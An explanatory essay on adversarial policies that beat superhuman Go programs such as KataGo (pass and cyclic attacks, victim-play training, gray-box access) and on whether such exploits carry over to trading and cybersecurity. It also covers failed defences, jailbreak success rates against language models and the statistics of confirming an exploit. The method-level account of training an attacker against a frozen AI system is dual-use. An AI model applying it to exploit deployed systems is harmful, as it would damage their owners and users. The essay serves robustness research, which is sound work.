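# Do exploits of game-playing AI carry over to markets and cybersecurity?

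## The Go exploits and the claim that they carry over

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail, and it usually plays badly against everyone else. The best-known examples come from the board game Go. In 2022, researchers trained programs that lost to amateurs but reliably beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023), closed with a warning that similar failures in automated financial trading or self-driving cars could have "dire consequences".

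Markets and computer networks resemble Go in that an agent faces opponents who gain when it fails. In most other ways they look different. Payoffs are noisy, agents get no list of legal moves, opponents come and go, and the machines are subject to human oversight and laws. How far the warning applies there depends on exactly what the attackers did in Go and under what conditions.

### How KataGo plays

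In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board then wins. Go is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

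Go programs overtook human players in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. KataGo, published by David Wu in 2019, works in much the same way and was the strongest publicly available Go program when the team attacked it. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a plain-language account of the same research, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) compare the two parts of such a program to intuition and simulation. The intuition is a neural network that, given a position, outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The simulation is Monte-Carlo tree search, which uses those outputs to follow many lines of play before the program chooses a move. The number of positions it examines before each move is called the number of visits, and more visits make the program stronger. Without search, KataGo was about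 as good as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was stronger than any human above roughly 128 visits.

KataGo learned by self-play, playing about 56.6 million games against itself. Training adjusted its network to favour the moves that search had preferred and to predict the winner correctly. A decent argument holds that self-play should protect a program against tricks. Each side benefits from any weakness in the other, so a trick that is easy to find should turn up during training, and further training should remove it. Idealised versions of self-play have even been proved to converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. But a long record of wins measures only average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs. It doesn't measure worst-case performance, which is how well the system does on the inputs that hurt it most, and those may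 never come up until somebody looks for them.

### Training an opponent for one victim

The method comes from earlier work on simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which one humanoid robot tries to reach a finish line and another tries to block it. The researchers left the runner unchanged and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted poses and won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by changing what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Across the experiments, training an adversary took under 3% of the time steps used to train the agent under attack, usually called the victim.

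Keeping the victim fixed does a lot of the work here. In a two-player game the next state of play depends on both sides' actions, which one can write as $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, where $s$ is the current state, $a_\alpha$ the adversary's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's. If the victim's strategy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, its action becomes one more feature of the surroundings, like friction or gravity:

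$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker now has a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is good at solving. Gleave and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

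Wang and colleagues brought this set-up to Go. Their attacker plays one side of the game and, like any player, can only place a stone or pass. It also has gray-box access, meaning it can get the victim's output for any input but has no access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access to it.

The adversary's network started with random weights. The terms of the attack didn't allow copying KataGo's weights, and the team also wanted a program that would explore for weaknesses, not just a slightly better KataGo. The network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network with a confident rating at the time. It trained by repeatedly playing against a frozen KataGo, a procedure the team call victim-play. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to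 imitate KataGo.

The attacking program's search also had to change. In self-play, a program looking ahead can model its opponent as a copy of itself. KataGo plays differently from the attacker, so whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's own network. This step needs gray-box access. This model of KataGo took little compute because it left out KataGo's search, and the attack still worked.

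The team also trained the adversary on a curriculum, because a random network loses nearly every game against a champion and has little to learn from. The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, the team raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

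### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first adversary to come out of this process used the "pass attack". It takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo spread over the rest, leaving a few stones of its own inside KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo's network rates the position as easily won, so KataGo passes too, which ends the game. In a game between humans, KataGo's side would have won, because both players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. But programs need an automatic scoring rule, and under the one used here, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders no stones but that player's. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's much larger area counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games, and in every game its estimated chance of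 winning after its final move was above 99.5%.

Some Go players objected that a trick that works only under computer rules is not a real exploit. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had met these rules most often in training, and that they had switched off every option for human-style play. That seems a fair answer. The attack was still limited, though, because it faded with even a little search and had stopped working by 32 visits. A hand-written rule also stopped it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had legal moves outside territory that was already secure. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

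The team ran the attack again, this time against the patched KataGo. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalled that they came to doubt it would work and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped.

The adversary had learned the cyclic attack. In one game that the team annotated, it plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary starts a small group that players would normally consider dead. KataGo's stones surround that group and eventually form a chain that closes into a ring. At move 74 the adversary begins to encircle the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. Until move 189 KataGo could have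 saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. Instead it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture.

Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the network counts a ring's liberties several times over and therefore rates the group as very safe. This could happen because information passes through the network's layers in something like a walk around the loop, with nothing to mark where the walk began. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo presumably had little training in judging them, but the adversary produces them in game after game.

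### Win rates, cost and transfer

The cyclic adversary examined only 600 positions per move throughout. Wang and colleagues give these results:

| Opponent | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no search (patched against the pass attack) | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |
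| Leela Zero | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 142 | 3.5% |

The 72% comes from 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. Any rate in that range is remarkable, because 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The numbers fell as KataGo searched more, so the extra search did help, but it came nowhere near removing the weakness. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five. These figures describe the KataGo of 2022, and people have since tried several repairs, including three in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

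Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is at most 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won about 65%. The pass adversary needed only 20.4 days, or 0.13%. The cyclic adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 56.6 million. This is a smaller share than its share of compute because much of the computing went into running KataGo's own search during victim-play. Six years of one processor's time is a large expense for a hobbyist but a very small one for a trading firm.

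The last two rows show results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it kept planning for the wrong replies. It nevertheless won 6.1% and 3.5% of games, respectively, while the best human players would struggle to win 1% against such programs. An attacker may therefore need no access to the target, only gray-box access to a similar system.

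The attack carried over to other programs better when humans played it than when the adversary software did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and could use it without a computer's help. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available there, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used the cyclic attack against more strong programs, including Fine Art and Sai. Most of the effort went into discovering the exploit, which had to be done only once.

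### Why a bad player can beat a champion

The adversaries are poor at Go. A novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month on KGS, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, meaning that the players can't be ranked in a single order where the higher always beats the lower.

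Wang and colleagues treat the adversary's losses to novices as evidence that it beats KataGo through an exploit. A stronger Go program could also beat KataGo without revealing a hidden flaw, but a program that beats KataGo and loses to novices must be relying on something specific to KataGo. They acknowledge a weakness in this test, which is that the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo when it played humans, so it was planning for the wrong player. They conjecture that a correct model would not have changed much, because the adversary did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

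The loop also shows that self-play can miss a weakness that only a strange and otherwise bad opponent would reach. The loop exists even at KataGo's level, although other researchers had argued that real games grow more transitive, with fewer such loops, as skill rises.

### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure for how badly a strategy can lose. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set it out as follows for a two-player zero-sum game:

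$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^{*} - v_i\big(\pi_i,\, b(\pi_i)\big), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)\big)$$

Here $v_i^{*}$ is the value of the game to player $i$ when both sides play perfectly, and $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response to strategy $\pi_i$, the opposing strategy that makes its result as low as possible. The shortfall $\delta_i$ is how far the agent's result against that best response falls below $v_i^{*}$. Exploitability is the average shortfall over the two seats, black and white in Go, hence the $\tfrac{1}{2}$. It measures how much more a best-responding opponent wins against the agent than it would against perfect play.

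The formula requires the exact best response, and finding it means working through the whole tree of possible games. This is infeasible for Go, which has something like $10^{170}$ decision points. A trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might exist. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and colours are split evenly, perfect play scores 0.5 on average. KataGo at 4,096 visits scored 0.027 against the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

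A program that resigns every game on the first move also scores 0.5 for exploitability. Timbers and colleagues use chess to show the problem with this. A strong player that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, yet nobody would call them equally good. They suggest also asking how hard the best response is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. They trained an attacker to look for the best response to a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. In their plain-language account, Gleave and colleagues treat this as a second, distinct exploit and as strong evidence that the whole AlphaZero approach is vulnerable. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* was less sure, because an earlier description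 of the AlphaZero flaw sounded to him a lot like the pass attack.

### From Go to markets and networks

The comparison with trading predates the Go work. In the robot paper, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues pointed out that an attacker in a financial market can send orders to an exchange, which then appear in the victim's data feed, but cannot alter anyone else's orders. Similarly, a Go player can place stones but cannot move the opponent's. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues extended the concern to critical infrastructure as well as automated trades, where "bad actors are incentivized to exploit" a flaw, and concluded that it was unwise for the time being to use AI systems in any security-critical setting. The Go paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and calls for testing attacks on strong systems in other games and settings.

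The Go result carries over to markets and cybersecurity only if systems in those fields have a weakness, an attacker can find it with few resources, and the attacker gains from exploiting it.

The claim that a weakness exists is the easiest to accept. Wang and colleagues assumed before they began that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. The same reasoning applies to any trading program or intrusion detector. Informed people disagreed beforehand, however. According to the researcher in the Alignment Forum discussion, around half of those who commented on the project told him that such a vulnerability was extremely unlikely, while the other half said it obviously existed and was not worth demonstrating. He had expected weaknesses to exist but did not know how easy they would be to find.

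The Go experiments showed something new about how few resources an attacker needs to find an exploit, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The adversary could play a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo, limited only by computing power and with no risk of being reported. Every game ended in a clear win or loss. An attacker who must practise on the live target has none of these advantages.

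The researchers assumed that exploiting the weakness was worthwhile. They scored a win as 1, losing had no penalty, and no money was at stake. One commenter in the same discussion thought that further flaws in Go programs might well go unfound because hardly anyone has a reason to look for them. Thieves and rival traders do have a reason, but they also have to deal with expenses, competitors and prosecutors.

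One of the three claims can be true when another is false, so the importance of a difference between Go and a market depends on which claim it affects. A law against market manipulation leaves the weakness in place and just as easy to find on a private copy of the program, but it changes what an attacker can expect to gain. A program that its owner retrains every night might have as many weaknesses as one that is never updated, and still be a poor target if each weakness disappears before the attacker finds it.

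## Whether Go is an easy case or a special case

KataGo's defeats are a bad sign for markets and computer networks if Go is an easier place to build a reliable AI system, but they may matter only to Go players if the game produces unusual weaknesses. Wang and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be "unusually challenging to exploit", so that a successful attack would suggest weaknesses in many other systems. Near the end of their paper, they concede that Go programs may be "unusually vulnerable".

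### The argument that Go should be easy

The fullest argument for treating Go as an easy case comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, in which much of the same team tried to repair KataGo. They gave four reasons why Go seemed a good place to look for a robust program, meaning one that holds up on the inputs that hurt it most. First, Go programs play far better than any human, whereas image classifiers and language models had struggled to surpass people. Second, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. Third, Go is adversarial and zero-sum, so a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. Fourth, the defenders knew what kind of attack to prepare for, because the cyclic attack is regular enough for people to understand it, copy it and teach a novice to stop it.

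The team tried three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The team concluded that if nobody can make strongly superhuman agents robust in a domain as self-contained as Go, it will probably be even harder in open-ended applications. Gleave drew the same inference for chatbots in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), where he saw "little prospect" of soon stopping the tricks that make them give out harmful information.

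This argument extends a conclusion from an easier case to a harder one, so its strength depends on whether each of the four features makes Go easier.

### Does skill bring robustness?

Before the Go work, one could reasonably expect stronger AI to be harder to exploit. The simulated robots that Gleave's earlier team attacked performed below human level, so perhaps they were fragile only because they weren't very good. In an online discussion of the Go results, Gleave gave two more reasons why he had been unsure the attack would succeed. First, an attacker has to beat KataGo's search as well as its network, and Monte Carlo tree search has a worst-case guarantee, though only if it can run forever. Second, image classifiers become harder to fool when they train on more data. After the experiments, he thought that robustness improves less with scale than he had believed.

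Strong programs other than KataGo have also failed. A participant in the same discussion recalled a small 2018 project that found a way to exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go at about the same time as the attack on KataGo, and their attack still won most games when the copy used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits the copy played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human.

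Extra search lowered the attackers' win rates in both studies, so strength gained through search gives some protection. Extra training had a less consistent effect. Wang and colleagues tested their adversaries on versions of KataGo from different stages of its training. An adversary that beat the final network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through, but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. An adversary that beat the early network did poorly against the later two. Training had evidently removed some weaknesses and introduced others. Wu, KataGo's creator, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

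The contrast between superhuman Go programs and weaker AI outside games is out of date. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that the best language models were "still subhuman at many tasks", which made KataGo look like the harder target. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* opens with a similar contrast but ends by recommending robustness tests in fields where frontier models "are beginning to attain new superhuman levels". As models in other fields become superhuman, Go programs lose any special advantage their skill gave them, and researchers can test directly whether stronger models in those fields are harder to attack.

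Recent figures for language models are mixed. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared how often automated attacks got harmful answers out of three Anthropic models. On the same 15,652 attempts, the success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, then 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The last figure is the least certain because a different attacking model ran that round, and Franco defends the increase but not its size. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring used in commercial products, which would lower all three rates.

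Most attempts failed against each model, so these success rates are far below the adversary's 97% against KataGo. The rates also measure something different, because Franco used ready-made attacking models, whereas the Go researchers trained an attacker specifically to beat KataGo. Franco's rates are more useful for showing how robustness changed across releases. It improved a great deal with one release, and the next release lost that gain.

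### Few moves, no trade-off and a known attack

A Go player has at most 362 options on a turn, counting the pass. That limit did not protect KataGo, because the cyclic attack needs only a long run of ordinary moves. But the limit also applies to the attacker. With more options on both sides, there would be more ways to fail but also more for an attacker to search, so it isn't obvious whether the attacker or the defender would benefit.

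In image recognition, a classifier trained to withstand tampered pictures may lose accuracy on ordinary ones. Perfect play in a zero-sum game involves no such trade-off. A perfect player gets at least the value of the game (the result when both sides play perfectly) against every opponent, so perfect play is the same as unexploitable play.

In simulated robotics, a system can perform well under normal conditions and very badly under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares six methods for training robots to cope with slightly falsified sensor readings. On one running task, the method with the highest undisturbed score (about 5,670 points) had the lowest score under its strongest attack (about −90). The method with the lowest undisturbed score (about 4,050) lost only about 25 points when attacked. On another task,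 that same method again had the lowest undisturbed score but lost more than four-fifths of it under attack.

Only a perfect Go player would escape the trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, and no one has built one. Real networks have limited size and training time, and robustness uses some of both. When the repair team trained KataGo against successive adversaries, they made 18% of its training games adversarial and accepted that its ordinary play might suffer. KataGo's own developers, who mainly want a strong program, at first started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. Go is less of an easy case here than the argument needs, because these developers seem to face much the same choice as a firm deciding how much profit on ordinary days to give up for protection against a rare attack.

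Knowing the attack in advance helped both sides. The defenders had a clear target, and the team trained most of the new attackers by starting with a copy of the old cyclic adversary, or an early version of it, and training that further against the defended program. Attackers elsewhere may not get such a head start. Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 different combinations of settings against each of six defended robots, and found little overlap between the combinations that produced the strongest 5% of attackers for each robot.

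They warn defenders that a robot can seem robust because its testers tried too few attackers. They tested each robot against 2,328 trained attackers and say that 30 to 200 is typical. The result is also discouraging for an attacker, who may have to repeat the search for every new target. Their attackers falsified what the robot observed instead of playing against it, so the comparison with a rival trader is loose.

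### Self-play, the network or the board

How far the weakness generalises also depends on its cause. A fault in one type of neural network would affect every system built on that type. A fault in self-play would affect systems that learn by playing against themselves, and a fault caused by rings of stones would be confined to Go.

Wu gave evidence that the ring causes the error in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay posted online in 2023. He edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the chain of stones no longer formed a ring, but kept the other relevant features, and the misjudgement went away. This fits his idea that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. He thought a convolutional network like KataGo's was naturally prone to this error, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Judging rings correctly would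 use more of the network's capacity, and rings come up too rarely in training to justify that.

Wu estimated that large rings matter in under 0.1% of natural games. If $p$ is the share of games with such a ring, then

$$\text{average error} = (1-p)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,e_{\text{ring}}$$

where the two $e$ terms are the chances of a misjudgement in each kind of game. With $p = 0.001$, a network that is wrong about every ring adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to its average error. Training has very little to correct. An opponent who can bring about a ring in nearly every game raises $p$ to almost 1, and the neglected term becomes the whole result.

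The ring is specific to Go, but this arithmetic applies to any system that learns from typical cases and then faces an opponent who can choose the cases. For it to apply to a market or a network, there only has to be some rare situation that an opponent can produce on purpose.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the outline of his account and had "genuinely no idea" whether another kind of network would do better. The repair team tested another kind by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program trained only on games against itself, reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals. After further training, the cyclic adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played the program before, won 2.5% of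 games against it at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the team allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

After ruling out convolution, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself, with the same strength and habits, sees little unusual play. It can learn to judge groups wrongly without either side ever punishing the error. One of the Go researchers, commenting on the 2023 essay, reported that some specialists consider it "textbook level material" that plain self-play fails to produce unexploitable strategies.

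The explanation is plausible, but it is supported mostly by ruling out alternatives. Neither Go paper tests it directly by attacking a Go program trained in another way. Other training methods include some that use a varied population of opponents and some, developed for poker and the board game Stratego, that aim for unexploitable play from the start. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the repair work, also leaves open the possibility that the trouble lies in the strategic dynamics of Go itself.

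Self-play can't be the general cause of such weaknesses, because attackers also fool image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures, and language models, which learn mostly from text. A trading program fitted to old prices might lack KataGo's particular fault but have others.

Other games add to the evidence that the trouble isn't confined to Go. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim has a simple solution. The player to move is losing exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, sum to zero. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 give $011 \oplus 101 \oplus 110 = 000$, so the player to move is losing. Taking one counter from the heap of 6 makes the sum nonzero, so the next player is winning. A player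 who can't see one of the heaps can't tell who is winning.

The program learned to play Nim well only when there were a few heaps. Zhou and Riis had expected a method this strong to cope with 50 or more, but it could not handle even ten, and on larger boards its estimate of who was winning was no better than a guess. They blame self-play less than the difficulty neural networks have in learning whether a count is odd or even. The result shows that self-play can leave large gaps in a program's play, even in a solved game. It is weaker evidence about hidden flaws in strong players, because this program was bad at large boards.

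Football is a closer parallel to KataGo. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) took an already trained, state-of-the-art agent for a football video game and searched systematically for match situations where other players would do better. The search found a range of them, including some where the agent mishandled the offside rule. No opponent had to lure the agent into these situations, so the study shows that the weaknesses exist but not that an opponent could bring them about in a match.

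### The "academic curiosity" debate

In the online discussion where Gleave explained his doubts, one participant called the Go result "basically of academic interest". The participant thought that the cause was probably known, that it involved large loops on a game board, and that new training would almost certainly remove the weakness.

Vojta Kovarik replied that the two camps were addressing different questions. He granted that people might never encounter another flaw in Go programs once this one was fixed, but thought that whether more flaws existed was a separate question. He doubted that the sceptic would offer odds of a thousand to one against researchers finding a new flaw in 50 researcher-years of searching. People in his camp saw Go as just one example of a failure common to deep learning systems, which was harmless in many uses but serious in others, such as cybersecurity or an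 economy with malicious actors.

He asked anyone who expected training to solve the problem for a testable prediction about which systems would be free of it, and when. He suspected that people in 2015 would have expected such exploits to work on image classifiers but not on vastly superhuman Go programs.

The sceptic made a prediction of sorts, and it has done badly so far. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training from December 2022, but the repair team could still beat the May 2024 version with a larger, more oblong ring. They also found a "gift attack" that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

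*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with a bug or two, or that people might keep finding new exploits however many they fixed. The evidence since then falls between these possibilities, somewhat closer to the second. People kept finding new exploits, but most of the reliable ones were variations on the ring. That looks like one deep misunderstanding that training has patched piecemeal, and we don't know whether KataGo also has many unrelated flaws.

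One commenter on the essay saw this as good news, since researchers had used AI to find a weakness that developers could then remove. That is fair if the system's owner looks for the weaknesses. Gleave's colleagues had been evenly split between calling the project hopeless and calling it pointless. Gleave suspected that the argument was less about facts than about culture, particularly how far AI researchers should adopt the habits of security professionals.

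The sceptic's remaining valid objection is that results from Go may not apply to markets. Even if more experiments showed that Go programs remain exploitable for another ten years, a bank still wouldn't know whether anyone could make money by exploiting its own programs.

### Hard to defend, but worth attacking?

Even if open-ended settings are harder to defend than Go, they are not necessarily easier to exploit for profit. The repair team tested whether a program avoids blunders no human would make, whether beating it takes a lot of computing, and whether extra search helps it recover, but not whether an attacker could profit.

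Let $L(\alpha)$ be what an attack $\alpha$ costs the victim, $G(\alpha)$ what it earns the attacker, and $C(\alpha)$ what it costs to find and carry out. A defender who wants a guarantee needs the worst case, $\max_\alpha L(\alpha)$, to be small. An attacker needs just one attack that they can actually find and for which

$$G(\alpha) > C(\alpha)$$

In Go, the attacker's gain $G$ equals the victim's loss $L$ because the game is zero-sum. Outside games the two can differ. A fault that shuts down a trading program for an afternoon could be expensive for its owner without benefiting anyone else. An open-ended system may have many more faults than KataGo but still few that benefit an attacker. It may also have a fault from which the attacker gains far more than the victim loses, as when a stolen password is useful well beyond the machine it came from. The zero-sum property that was supposed to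 make Go easy to defend also guaranteed that any successful attack would benefit the attacker.

The computing requirements don't all favour the attacker either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that, over nine rounds of attack and repair, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The team still think attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to cope with attacks that nobody has found yet. That is right for someone who needs a guarantee, but a thief who has to pay to develop each new attack, and loses it at the next repair, is in a weaker position than this reasoning suggests.

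Go and markets also differ in how much incentive people have to look for flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to play against and analyze games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. A serious flaw can evidently survive years of public use when finding it earns nothing. In a market, people are paid to look, so the easy flaws in a long-established system should mostly be gone, and the rest should be harder to find than KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. A newly deployed agent has not had that scrutiny, and the first people to test it thoroughly may be hoping to profit.

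## Noisy payoffs and how many trials an exploit takes to find

In Go, an attacker can easily recognise a flaw in a program, because every game ends in a win or a loss decided only by the two players' moves. This is harder with a trading program, because most of the profit or loss on a single trade comes from price movements that the attacker didn't cause. A trader can exploit a real weakness and still lose money for a month, or make money for a month while trying to exploit one that doesn't exist. This noise increases the number of trials an attacker needs to tell whether an exploit works, though it doesn't change the size of the weakness.

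### Counting the trials

Suppose an attacker tries the same trick $n$ times and averages the payoffs. If single payoffs vary with standard deviation $sd$, the average varies with standard deviation $sd/\sqrt{n}$, called the standard error. The attacker can go wrong by believing in a worthless trick that got lucky. To hold the risk of such a false alarm to 5%, the average must come out at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The attacker can also dismiss a trick that works. To catch a working trick 80% of the time (80% power), its true mean payoff must lie a further 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Both numbers come from the normal distribution, which the average of many payoffs roughly follows. Setting the mean equal to $(1.645 + 0.842) \times sd/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

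$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times sd}{mean}\right)^2$$

An adversary that wins 60% of its games of Go has a mean payoff 0.1 above the break-even rate of one half. The standard deviation of a single game is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.49$, so the formula gives about 150 games. For a trading trick with an edge of 0.01% per trade and a standard deviation of 0.5%, it gives about 15,500 trades, because the standard deviation is 50 times the edge instead of about 5 times. The formula squares this ratio, so a trick with half the edge needs four times as many trades.

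Go results also become less noisy as the attacker improves. The formula is hardly necessary for an adversary that wins 97% of the time, since an evenly matched player would win five games in a row only about 3% of the time. In trading, the standard deviation stays near 0.5% however good the trick is, because it comes from other people's buying and selling.

Fees increase the number of trades needed. Suppose the trick gains 0.03% per trade before costs and fees take 0.02%, leaving 0.01%. An attacker would need about 1,700 trades to establish that the victim is making a mistake, but the full 15,500 to establish that exploiting it is profitable.

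Investors usually do the same sum with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns (strictly, the return above that of a safe investment). Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, points out that this ratio multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ is simply the t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the average exceeds zero. For a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio $S$ observed over $Y$ years,

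$$t \approx S\sqrt{Y}$$

A t-statistic of 2 is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously, and a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach it. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, Lo (2002) showed that when returns are independent and normally distributed, the ratio's standard error is $\sqrt{(1 + S^2/2)/n}$, where $S$ is the ratio per period and $n$ is the number of periods. With daily data the $S^2$ term is tiny, so the standard error of the yearly ratio is about $1/\sqrt{Y}$ after $Y$ years, or 0.5 after four.

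If the true ratio is 1, the t-statistic will average 2 after four years and fall short of 2 about half the time. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Pav's table gives $6.2/S^2$ years, which is the formula above in other units. At a ratio of 0.5, that would be about 25 years.

These estimates assume that each result is independent of the last. If successive results have a correlation of 0.2, Pav's correction raises the number of trades needed from 15,500 to about 23,000. Lo found that ignoring such correlation in monthly returns could overstate a hedge fund's yearly Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. A fund that seems to have a ratio of 1.65 and need about a year and a half of data may really have a ratio of 1 and need four years.

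The time these trials take depends on how fast the attacker can trade. A program that makes 1,000 trades a day completes 15,500 in about three weeks. A person who makes ten a day needs six years, and by then the edge will probably have decayed. *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) makes the same point about honest trading, where a high-frequency firm gathers enough evidence in months but a slow strategy with a ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years.

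Strategies that trade slowly can be practically impossible to test. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a study of how researchers select trading strategies, used 322 days of data on Chinese exchange-traded funds. With a minimum holding period of 30 days, each strategy could make at most 10 to 13 trades. To reach a t-statistic of 2, a strategy that earned 1.25% per trade, with a standard deviation of 6%, would have needed 93 trades, and one that earned 0.5% would have needed 576. Requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect would raise these counts to about 143 and 890. The researchers calculated that comparing whole portfolios would take roughly 37 years of data, and instead planted effects of known size in the data to see whether their methods could find them.

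### Confirming an exploit and discovering one

The formula applies to testing an exploit that someone has already thought of. Finding one usually takes much more work. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on about a million games, nearly 7,000 times the 150 needed to confirm a 60% win rate. They trained the simpler pass attack on about 92,000.

Each game had a clear result, but the results gave the untrained network little information at first because it lost almost every game. If it won one game in 10,000 by accident, it would need about 30,000 games for a 95% chance of at least one win.

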